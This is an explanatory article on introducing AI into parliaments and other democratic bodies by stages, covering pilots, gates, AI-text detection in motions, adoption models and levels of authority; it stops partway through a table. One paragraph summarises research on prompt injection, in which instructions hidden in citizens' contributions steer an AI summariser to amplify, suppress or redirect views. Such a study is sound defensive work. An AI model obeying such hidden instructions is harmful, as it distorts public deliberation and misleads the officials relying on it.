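# Introducing AI into democratic institutions by stages: trials, regulation and elections

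## What it means to introduce AI into democratic institutions by stages

Democratic institutions are the bodies through which citizens choose, instruct and check the people who govern them. They include legislatures and the election bodies that run votes. They also include public consultations, in which a government asks for comments on a plan, and citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Ministries count too, because they answer to elected politicians.

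Many democratic institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI), often without rules for it. One view, called staged deployment, is that they should introduce a system in steps, expanding its reach or authority only if the results of the last step justify it. Under this approach, laws set the limits of each step, and elections let voters change the direction of deployment.

Most of the systems in question are language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they produce new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The output is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, and it can carry out a task of many steps without a person approving each one. The difference matters in a parliament because a clerk who asks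 a chatbot for a letter sees it before it goes out, while an agent may send the letter before the clerk has seen it.

### What the systems do

*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) sorts the field by the area of democratic life that AI affects: elections and campaigns, citizen deliberation, government services, and the wider condition of society. Sorting by the job the system does is more useful for planning a trial, because the job largely determines how much harm a mistake would do.

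The mildest use of AI is informing citizens, for example by telling a resident which committee has a bill and when it meets. A general chatbot may guess the answer. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes a portal built by the National Assembly of Mauritius that instead works from the parliament's own records. The next use is drafting and analysing texts, such as motions, speeches, research notes and comparisons of amendments. The user is normally a politician or member of staff, who can correct the output and takes responsibility for it.

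When an AI system summarises public input, it comes between citizens and the people they are trying to reach. According to George and Klaus, the state programme Engaged California collected residents' views through a platform called Ethelo and used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to help make sense of them. No official reads every comment in a large consultation closely, so an argument left out of the summary may also be missing from the debate.

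An AI system can also represent people. An AI delegate follows politics, advises or votes on behalf of one person, and is called a digital twin if it is built to predict that person's choices. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with a chapter on using AI to support vote delegation, in which people hand their vote to somebody else.

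The last stage is deciding, where the AI's output itself determines who gets what, and it meets the strongest resistance. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in the European Union's institutions. Members of the Parliament held that AI should not replace political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The POPVOX Foundation, which publishes Rey's newsletter, takes a similar position on legislatures. It says that voting, signing and authenticating the official record should always be done by humans, while AI can take on more of the drafting and monitoring.

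These jobs overlap. Ranking complaints by urgency in a summary is partly a decision, even if a committee signs the result. Planners therefore have to specify both the AI's job and its level of authority, meaning how binding its output is.

### Redesign and stepwise trial

Suppose a country passes a law that gives every adult an AI delegate from 1 January. The delegates read each bill and vote on it for their owners, and parliament keeps only the power to propose bills. The same law abolishes committee hearings because the delegates make them redundant. This country is adopting a complete redesign at once, so it gets its first evidence of how the new institution works when everybody already depends on it.

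Suppose a parliamentary committee receives 4,000 comments on a housing bill. Before starting, it writes down how many missed arguments it would tolerate from a language model. Staff summarise the comments as they always have. The model summarises them too, but the committee sees that version only after it has finished its work, when it compares the two. If the model misses no more arguments than the committee allowed, the committee uses it openly on the next bill, with staff checking. Otherwise, the committee either drops the model or fixes it and repeats the test.

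The second example, also invented, contains the main parts of the method. The test on the housing bill is a pilot, a time-limited trial of a system in a real institution with a limited number of users or decisions. The comparison against a threshold set beforehand is a gate, a point at which the institution decides whether to expand, change or stop its use of the system. Many public bodies run pilots without gates. They may learn something, but nothing obliges them to act on it, so a disappointing system can still spread.

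"Stages" can also refer to the order in which an institution prepares for AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, recommends starting with governance, then data, then technology. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, reports that Unathi Thosago, chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, objected to this order at a conference in Brussels and argued for working on all three at once. Rey agrees with Thosago, partly because AI can help to put the data in order, for example by digitising old records. Both approaches are compatible with staged deployment, which requires that expansion depend on results but does not specify how much an institution must prepare before the first small test.

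People who favor stages can be as ambitious as the redesigner. The handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce has a chapter presenting democracy as a "living experiment", which societies constantly test and revise, and the same chapter calls for bold reimagining where existing designs fail. A reformer could hold both views and want AI delegates eventually, but would disagree with the redesigner about what has to happen before the law passes.

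Legitimacy is one of the results that should count at a gate, and a decision can have it in one sense but not in another. In the normative sense, a decision is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to do so and used a procedure that deserves respect. In the measured sense, legitimacy is people's willingness to accept a decision, even one they dislike, which researchers can study with surveys and experiments. If the housing committee's model leaves out comments written in poor English and nobody notices, acceptance of the final bill may stay high, but the procedure has still wronged the people who wrote those comments. The public also sometimes rejects a fair and lawful procedure because it distrusts the machine. A pilot can measure acceptance, but settling whether the authority is rightful takes argument, and often a court or a legislature.

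### Parliaments are not starting from zero

Many parliaments appear to be past choosing their first AI system. In preliminary data for 2026, 88% of parliaments reported using AI, according to the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments. This figure is self-reported, and it counts a parliament where one office transcribes debates with AI the same as one where every member uses AI daily. In November the IPU published the full survey, which covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Rey quotes the survey's finding that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed".

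The texts that individual politicians publish give a better view of what they do. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI-written passages in Swedish motions, which are proposals from members of parliament, and in British written statements, which ministers use to inform Parliament. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and Edinburgh Napier University.

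The researchers began with 1,400 texts per country from 2014 to 2020 and treated them as human work because chatbots were not yet in common use. A language model summarised each text. Then, in a fresh session, a model wrote a full text from the summary alone, which is roughly how a busy politician might use one. This produced human and AI texts on the same subjects, which the researchers used to build an AI-text detector for each language.

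The detector is simple enough to inspect. Every word and every pair of adjacent words has a weight. If a word occurs *a* times in the AI texts and *h* times in the human ones, its weight starts at (*a* − *h*)/(*a* + *h*), so a word found only in AI texts starts at +1 and one found only in human texts at −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, and calls the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. No single word decides the result. For instance, the models tended to write "United Kingdom" where people wrote "UK", but replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" in a sample AI text lowered its score only from about 13.6 to 8.8, still well above the threshold.

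Suvanto and colleagues used the detectors to classify whole texts from 2021 to April 2026. They also ran the detectors on each paragraph separately and flagged any text with at least one paragraph classified as AI-written. For this second method, they counted only paragraphs with scores extreme enough that the detector had been right at least 98% of the time in validation.

| Sweden (session) | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Britain (year) | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
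|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% | 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |

The first row for each country shows the detector's error rate, because it covers texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when any flag was almost certainly a false alarm. For whole texts, there was one false alarm per country. The paragraph method has a higher error rate, at 1.0% in Sweden and 2.4% in Britain. After correcting for these errors, the Swedish share for 2025–26 is about 8.5%, up from almost zero four years earlier. Delaryd (2026), in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* ("More and more motions are written with AI"), estimates that around 300 motions in the last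 session were written with AI.

The British paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, almost all of which preceded ChatGPT, so some of the early rise probably reflects changes in official prose. The jump in 2026 is too large to explain that way, though the data for that year cover only four months. The researchers warn against ranking Britain and Sweden because the detectors, the languages and how well the models handle those languages all differ. The sources differ too, since the British texts come from government and the Swedish ones from members of parliament.

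The Swedish analysis also left out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, which were more than half of those filed, so "nearly one in ten" describes only the longer ones. The detector can miss AI-written text too. When the researchers asked a model to make one AI-written sample sound more human, its score fell just below the cutoff. A politician who rewrites a chatbot's draft may well escape notice, and the detector can't identify AI use when a politician researches a motion with AI but writes it by hand.

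None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched them for the names of common chatbots and related terms, then read every match. The IPU's non-binding guidelines advise parliaments to label AI-assisted documents. Rey reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies, by contrast, requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document and forbids citing a fully automated one as an official source. In the European Union, new transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, too late to apply to the motions in the study. The rules exempt AI used only for editing, and Delaryd quotes Suvanto calling the regulation rather vague.

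### Undeclared use and the missing comparison group

Undeclared use means that politicians or staff use AI without permission or disclosure. Some sources, including the IPU, call it shadow AI. It raises concerns about trust and about confidential drafts passing through outside companies' systems. It also creates a more technical problem for anyone who wants to introduce AI through trials.

A trial normally compares people who have the new system with people who do not. Suppose an official drafting tool saves each researcher ten hours a month. Everyone in the test group uses it, but 40% of the comparison group already uses a private chatbot that works equally well. The comparison group therefore saves an average of four hours per person, and the tool's measured benefit falls from ten hours to six. If the parliament required a benefit of eight hours to move to the next stage, it would reject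 a tool that does what its makers promised. The trial would also make the tool look safer than it is if private chatbots put false claims into motions as often as the official tool does, because these errors would appear in both groups.

Banning AI in the comparison group probably would not stop people there from using it. The IPU reports that officials at the Rome meeting found that prohibition alone rarely works, since staff who lack a suitable official tool use whatever is available. Some members even buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract the institution controls. Evaluators also can't reliably detect AI use by reading the work. In earlier experiments that Suvanto and colleagues review, people typically identified AI-written text little better than chance.

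Trials can still be useful where undeclared use of AI is common, but many of them will compare a supervised tool with an unsupervised one. That may be the more practical comparison for an institution whose staff will use AI anyway. One parliament at the Rome meeting built an approved gateway through which staff could connect their own AI systems to tested infrastructure. The European Parliament is building a platform that gives its members approved access to several companies' models (Stanciuc, 2026, *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*). For such institutions, the first stage is largely finding out how people already use AI and bringing that use into the open. A parliament that skips this stage will not know the baseline for its later results.

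After that, the work follows a rough order. Someone has to make the case that a trial is worth running, then choose a use and decide how much authority the output will have. The trial needs a legal basis with limits and an end date. Before the pilot starts, its designers must settle what they will compare and what result would change their minds. The institution then runs the pilot, learns how the public responds, and decides whether to expand the system, change it or stop. Voters have a say on the whole process through elections, referendums or citizens' assemblies. The last task is keeping the ability to go back, but this work has to start by the first pilot, because that is when contracts, habits and lost skills begin to accumulate.

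## Why test first: the argument and its limits

The argument for staged deployment has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which designs for using AI in democratic institutions work.
2. Some harms appear only when people use a system for real purposes.
3. Mistakes cost less when they affect fewer people.
4. People can judge a new institution well only after they have seen it at work.

The conclusion that institutions should introduce AI by stages depends on two further assumptions, which advocates rarely spell out. A small trial has to reveal something about how the system would behave at full scale, and the institution has to be able to stop using the system after the trial. If either assumption fails, a trial may waste time or make a bad system look properly tested.

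The weakest premise is that people need to see AI in use before they can judge it. Experience does help them decide whether an AI summary is fair or a parliamentary chatbot is useful. But they can object to a machine casting votes in parliament without seeing it tried, just as they can object to hereditary rule without having lived under a king.

### An old idea about reform

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that governments should treat policies as working hypotheses, which they act on, watch and revise. He thought the people who live under a policy should help watch it, and compared them to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even though an expert shoemaker may know best how to mend it.

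Karl Popper made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which contrasts "piecemeal social engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Popper objected to the blueprint partly because a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change produced which result, so it can't learn from its mistakes. It will also hear less criticism, because a plan that takes decades makes complaints look like obstruction.

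The psychologist Donald Campbell turned this outlook into a method in "Reforms as Experiments" (1969). One of his cases was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. Campbell pointed out that 1955 had been an unusually bad year, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. He also saw that an honest evaluation is politically risky for officials who have promised that a reform will work, so they avoid it. He thought they would do better to commit to solving the problem, and to trying something else if the first remedy fails.

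In "A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism" (1998), the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel asked how separate local experiments could produce shared knowledge. In their scheme, local bodies may try their own solutions if they report the results in a comparable form. A central body then uses the best results to raise the standard for everybody. Parliaments could do the same with AI transcription, for instance, if they agreed on how to count errors.

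These writers mostly had in mind reforms that stay the same while people study them, such as speed limits. A language model can change during a study because its supplier keeps replacing it.

### Hidalgo's dial

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, has made one of the most ambitious proposals for experimenting with democracy. His *Augmented Democracy* suggests giving each participant a digital twin that predicts their votes on the bills before parliament. Adding up the predictions would estimate how much support a bill would have had if the participants had voted on it directly.

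The twin would learn from information that its owner volunteers and can withdraw at any time. Owners would provide some of it deliberately, by answering surveys or correcting wrong predictions. The rest could come from records they create anyway, such as their reading and purchase histories. To keep one company from controlling the system, Hidalgo would have many providers run it, as with email, and let users choose their prediction algorithm from an open market. Each person's predictions would stay private, but the system could publish totals, along with the accuracy and bias of each algorithm.

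Hidalgo does not propose replacing parliament. The experimental systems would be unofficial and have no effect on policy, and professional politicians would still write the bills at first. The idea offers a "dial" that sets how many decisions pass to the twins. If every twin simply copied the votes of its owner's elected representative, the outcome would be the democracy that already exists. From there, a society could hand the twins one decision in a million, or most of them.

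Hidalgo favors twins over having people vote online themselves because people lack time and attention, and better communication technology does not supply either. Madrid let residents decide on about €30 million of public investment through its Decide Madrid website, but only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that lets citizens vote on Senate bills had run for over a decade and still drew only a few thousand votes per bill.

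Hidalgo admitted that neither people nor technology was ready, complaining that Amazon's assistant Alexa could not understand song requests in Spanish. His reason for starting anyway was "the power of play". A toy system lets people learn things they cannot learn by waiting for a finished technology, such as how often a twin should ask for its owner's views, whether a stated preference should expire, and whether abortion law needs a different procedure from renaming a library.

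Language models have since made it easier to build simple digital twins of voters. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models predicted better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's, so the twins captured some individual preferences that can't be predicted from party loyalty. Newer models may well do better, but choosing between two proposals is much easier than judging a 200-page bill.

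A deeper limit of testing a system unofficially is that success at low stakes is weak evidence of success at higher ones. In *A case for democracy's digital playground*, the political theorist Petr Špecián proposes testing new institutions in simulated worlds similar to online games, and argues that the stakes need careful tuning. If they are too low, participants don't take the task seriously, and if they are too high, participants cling to what they know. When a digital twin's votes don't count, the stakes are low, so its owner has little reason to correct it and lobbyists have little reason to deceive it. Both would have more reason to do so if the stakes rose.

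Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, propose more than experiments in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). *How AI Could Save Democracy Instead of Destroying It*, a review of the book, lists their five steps: regulate the development of AI, resist harmful uses, experiment responsibly with democratic ones, update institutions, and build democratic principles into the technology. On this view, people should resist some uses rather than pilot them. But at a Data & Society event, *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), Schneier also warned that people who see only propaganda and bias in AI will be unable to steer it.

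In the book extract *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) urge governments to support an alternative to corporate AI. They concede that public bodies can be corrupt too, but argue that voters have some control over them. This matters for trials because a parliament that tests a company's product can find out whether it works but may still have no say over the next version.

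### What a trial is worth

A small calculation shows when testing first is worthwhile. Suppose a tool would run for ten years. There is a 60% chance that it is good and brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 40% chance that it is bad and does harm of 20 a year. The units could be millions of euros, if a parliament is willing to assign a monetary value to harms such as a missed argument.

On average the tool is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 a year, so an institution that adopts it everywhere at once and can never go back should expect a total of −20 over the ten years.

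Now suppose the institution runs a one-year trial on 5% of cases and adopts the tool only if it proves good. The average loss from the trial is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Over the remaining nine years, there is a 60% chance of gaining 90, for an average gain of 54, and otherwise the institution gains and loses nothing. The average total is 53.9. A third choice is to adopt the tool everywhere and, if it turns out bad, drop it after a year without losing anything by the switch. The average loss in the first year is then 2, and the average total is 54 − 2 = 52.

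| Strategy | 60% chance that the tool is good | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, with no way back | −20 | 70 |
| Test on 5% for a year, then adopt if good | 53.9 | 81.35 |
| Adopt everywhere, with free reversal after a year | 52 | 88 |

Most of the gain from testing first comes from being able to drop a tool that fails. If the chance of success is 60%, testing first beats full adoption with free reversal by only 1.9, while both beat irreversible adoption by more than 70. At 90%, full adoption with free reversal is better than testing first, because the trial keeps a probably good tool from 95% of cases for a year. These two strategies tie when the chance of success is two thirds, where the tool's average value is zero.

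Reversal is rarely free, though, and an institution that fully adopts a bad tool bears the cost of going back. At 90% confidence that the tool is good, testing first becomes the better choice again once that cost exceeds 66.5, or a little over three years of the bad tool's damage. If reversal is impossible, the institution should be about 95% sure the tool is good before skipping the trial. Staging is therefore worthwhile when reversal is costly or confidence is low.

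All these figures depend on the trial always giving the right verdict. Suppose the verdict is right only 80% of the time, for good and bad tools alike, and that adoption afterwards is permanent. The institution then rejects some good tools and keeps some bad ones for nine years, and the expected value drops from 53.9 to 28.7. If the verdict is right less than about 57% of the time, following it is worse than never starting.

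A second chance to stop recovers much of the loss. If the institution can still drop the tool without penalty after the first year of full use, and by then knows whether it works, the 80% trial is worth 41.5. This is a reason to have a gate after that first year as well as before expansion.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have built more general versions of this calculation. They disagree about whether caution is worthwhile, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

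Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector only when

gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck.

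Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss covers all future years. If switching back were always possible, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology wherever it was better today.

Gradual adoption is better when *η* is above zero. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so *μ* falls and more sectors pass the test. In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that adopt the technology could not go back. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption takes around 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

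In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly because damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with a very large future. But the figures are sensitive to the growth rate. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year weighs as much as 71 years of the initial loss. At 3.8% growth, it weighs as much as 500 years. A parliament should therefore not treat the "60 years" figure as advice about a chatbot. In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also say that adoption "typically" accelerates over time, and they tie the slower adoption of faster-growing technologies to large damages.

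Their result about the order of adoption is more useful here. A regulator can improve on unrestricted adoption by letting sectors where the technology would do little damage adopt it first, and making sectors where it could do more damage wait until a set date. For a parliament, this might mean using AI to transcribe debates before using it to rank citizens' complaints.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the case where they learn only by using it. In this two-period model, a technology brings a benefit *b* and, with probability *μ*, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first period equals the share of cases in which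 they use it.

When adoption is reversible, using the technology everywhere in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *δ* is the weight of the second period. The last term is the value of carrying on if the technology proves safe. Full adoption therefore pays whenever *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the payoff formula gives a plus.) The tool in the worked example has *b* = 10 and *d* = 30. Without learning, a planner should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one third. With learning and two equally important periods, the limit rises to one half, so a tool with a 40% chance of being harmful is worth adopting in order to find out.

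Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner adopt more slowly. A mildly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise not adopt at all, may start with a small amount of use in the hope of encouraging results. This is close to staged deployment, and it suggests that staging suits cases where doubts are real, going back is hard, and any harm will become clear only through use.

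But under Gans's learning rule, a small pilot gives little evidence that a tool is safe. If a trial on 5% of cases has a 5% chance of exposing a harmful tool, a clean result lowers the probability of harm only from 40% to about 39%. The trial would have to cover a quarter of cases before a clean result justified going ahead. The rule is too pessimistic for many faults. For example, a summariser that regularly drops arguments will do so in the first hundred comments. The rule fits better where harm depends on how society adapts to widespread use.

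Neither model includes politics. Dewatripont and Roland (1995) add it in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, with a model based on Eastern Europe's move from planned economies to markets, in which nobody knows how reforms will turn out or who will lose by them. Gradual packages may be easier to start than a "big bang" because they can be reversed early. In the worked example, a legislature that would vote down the whole reform at −20 can accept a first step if it has that option. Dewatripont and Roland add that reformers should order the steps so that each one creates supporters for the next.

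That last piece of advice has a drawback for AI in a parliament. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* describes both approaches as ways to make reform irreversible, one through speed and the other by building a constituency for reform at each stage. Reformers in Eastern Europe wanted this because they feared a return to the old system, but a parliament testing AI needs to be able to reverse course. If the first pilot gives a supplier a contract and a department a budget to defend, both will support the next step whatever the results show.

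### AI changes faster than trials report

The AI tools tested in a careful trial may be out of date by the time it ends. For example, in a trial from February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI tools. It began a new trial that August. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The margin of error for each result included zero effect.

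Selection bias was a worse problem for the new trial than outdated tools. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial was losing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR called its data an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study. Parliamentary staff who rely on chatbots might also refuse to join a trial that requires them to work without them.

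The pace has since picked up. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

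METR also measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original series. At that rate, if a pilot lasts a year and parliament takes six months to discuss the report, the task length would double four and a half times over that period, an increase of about 23-fold.

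Progress is slower on work that nobody can check automatically. In the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a summary treats a citizen's argument fairly seems closer to these tasks than to coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

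Even if AI improves more slowly at judgment, some results of a slow trial will be out of date by the time it ends, while others will still be useful. The error rate of this year's model will soon be obsolete. A set of 4,000 comments with careful human summaries stays useful much longer, and a committee can run each new model on it within days. What a committee learns from a pilot about staff who stop checking the AI's work, or about citizens who want to know how an office handled their letter, should also remain useful after the model is replaced.

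The speed of AI development also weakens the case for sweeping reform, since a law that fixes today's AI design in place goes out of date as fast as a trial's results. The objection does rule out a two-year pilot followed by a single permanent decision. It also means a failed trial should not settle the question for long, because the next model may not have the same fault.

### The cost of waiting

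Every trial withholds the tool from some people. In the worked example, testing a good tool on 5% of cases for a year gives up a benefit of 9.5, but this total does not show who loses it. Suppose the tool translates committee hearings into a minority language for which parliament has no interpreters. Speakers of that language go another year without being able to follow the debates, and nobody else loses anything from the delay.

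Existing democratic institutions never had to pass a trial. Judging by Decide Madrid's voting figures, some existing channels reach few people, and a consultation in which nobody reads all the comments is a poor standard for judging AI's safety. According to an article on the technology site Built In, AI's use in democracy "will never be possible" if people set too many requirements first.

A trial should test the old procedure along with the new one. If staff summaries miss 15% of the arguments, a committee should not reject a model for missing 10%. An institution can also begin with the people it serves worst. They then get both the benefits and the errors first, and a translation that drops the word "not" hurts the minority the trial was meant to help. Starting with them seems acceptable only if they have a say in the trial and keep whatever service they had before.

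The objection holds for some tools. Live captions on a parliamentary broadcast, for example, are easy to switch off and probably useful, so a year-long pilot would be needlessly cautious. They belong in the 90% column of the table, where immediate adoption is the better choice.

### Harms at full scale and the problem of late control

Some effects of a technology come from how people respond once it is widely used. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in a short test but changes behaviour when everyone uses it. In a parliament, the equivalent might be lobbyists learning to write for an AI summariser. Hardly anyone will bother while one committee uses the tool on one bill, but if every committee depends on it, consultants will sell submissions written so that their main points appear in the summary.

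Researchers can test for some of this earlier by attacking the system themselves. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the AI inside an ordinary contribution. Gudiño-Rosero used opinions from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to simulate attacks meant to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the group's consensus. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. A committee could run such attacks during a pilot, but it would catch only the tricks its testers think of.

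Expanding in steps also helps. Gans makes the pessimistic assumption that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of cases using the tool. Under that assumption, an institution that moves from 5% to 20% to 50% of cases has a 62% chance of discovering a harmful tool before full adoption, compared with 5% from the small pilot alone. The remaining 38% chance of missing the harm exists because a whole society's reaction can't be tested in advance, so monitoring has to continue after the last expansion.

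Once a technology's harms become clear, going back may be hard. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology early on but doesn't yet know what needs changing, and that by the time it knows, change has become expensive and slow. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Gans similarly argues that by the time AI's harms emerge, developers may have gone too far with one design to switch to a safer one.

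Institutions deploy AI in stages to learn about it faster than the deployment becomes hard to reverse, but they may not succeed. A pilot on 5% of cases is easy to end but may show little, and by the time AI handles 50% and the evidence is much better, the old procedure may already be gone. Small steps can also add up to a loss of control that nobody chose, even if each one passed its test.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that remain easy to correct, even if they are somewhat less efficient. For the housing committee, that could mean keeping enough staff who can summarise comments by hand and having them do so for some bills every year. If the committee lets them go after the first successful pilot, stopping at the next gate would leave it with no summaries.

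## Choosing what to test and how much authority to give it

Choosing a first trial involves deciding how much authority to give the AI, because a trial is easiest to end when its output binds nobody. For example, a language model can either suggest an order for handling housing complaints or set the order itself. It makes the same mistakes either way, but a clerk has a chance to catch them when the model only suggests the order.

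An AI output can have one of four levels of authority:

- **Unofficial:** the institution takes no account of it. Hidalgo's digital twins would start here.
- **Advisory:** an official considers it and then decides.
- **Binding unless a person objects:** it takes effect by default, but somebody has the power and the time to stop it.
- **Binding:** it takes effect, and only an appeal, a court or a new decision can change it.

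An AI system may have more authority in practice than the rules give it. A clerk who receives 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each and will probably approve most of them unread. Planners should base the system's level of authority on what staff will have time to do.

Three further questions help to grade a proposal. How bad is an error? Would anybody notice it? Can the institution undo it? A rough formula combines them:

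expected damage = number of errors × [*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*].

Here *q* is the share of errors that people notice in time to undo them, *c* is the cost of fixing one, and *d* is the damage from one that stands. If a captioning tool makes 1,000 errors a year, viewers catch 95% of them, a fix costs 1 and an uncaught error does 5 in damage, the total is 1,200. Viewers catch most of these errors because they can see a garbled caption. A tool that ranks complaints might make only 100 errors, but people catch just 10% of them because hardly anyone looks for complaints ranked at the bottom. If a fix still costs 1 and each uncaught error does 50 in damage, the total is 4,510.

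A sensible way to choose a first trial is to exclude any use whose worst likely error the institution could not absorb, then pick the remaining use from which it would learn most. This is usually a task that staff already struggle with, that comes up often, and whose results people can judge. The safest proposal is not always the best choice, because the institution may learn nothing from it.

### What the Democracy Levels rate

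The similar-looking scale in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much power a single authority, such as an AI company, has passed to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None: the authority writes the rules alone |
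| L1 | Recommends rules, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Writes the rules, which apply unless the authority amends or vetoes them in a way fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Writes rules that the authority cannot veto, if they are feasible |
| L4 | As L3, but also starts automatically when a preset condition arises |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes, within a system of checks and balances |

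The Democracy Levels measure how much power the public has, and the levels of authority measure how binding an AI's output is. A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. If a company writes its own rules for an AI that deletes posts without review, the AI's output is binding but the rule-making process is at L0. If a citizens' assembly sets binding rules for a chatbot that only drafts letters, the rule-making process is at L3 and the chatbot is advisory.

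Two of the framework's ideas do carry over to AI trials. First, moving from L1 to L2 changes what a process has to produce, because advice can be vague but a default decision has to be ready to apply. A committee that wants to make an AI's summary binding unless somebody objects would need a much more exact summary than the one it tested as advice. Second, authority can differ by subject and can expire, as in Ovadya and colleagues' example of an L3 process that binds for two years. They also warn that moving up a level with a poor process can commit an institution to a bad decision.

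### Four proposals, graded

Suppose a parliament receives four proposals for its first trial. The grades below are judgments, and another parliament might reasonably give different ones.

| Proposal | Authority | How bad is an error? | Would anyone notice? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising consultation replies | Advisory | Moderate: an argument drops out of the debate | Seldom, unless staff read the originals | Yes, until the committee decides |
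| Drafting a bill | Advisory | Severe if a bad clause becomes law | Often, though subtle faults can slip through | By amendment, after some harm |
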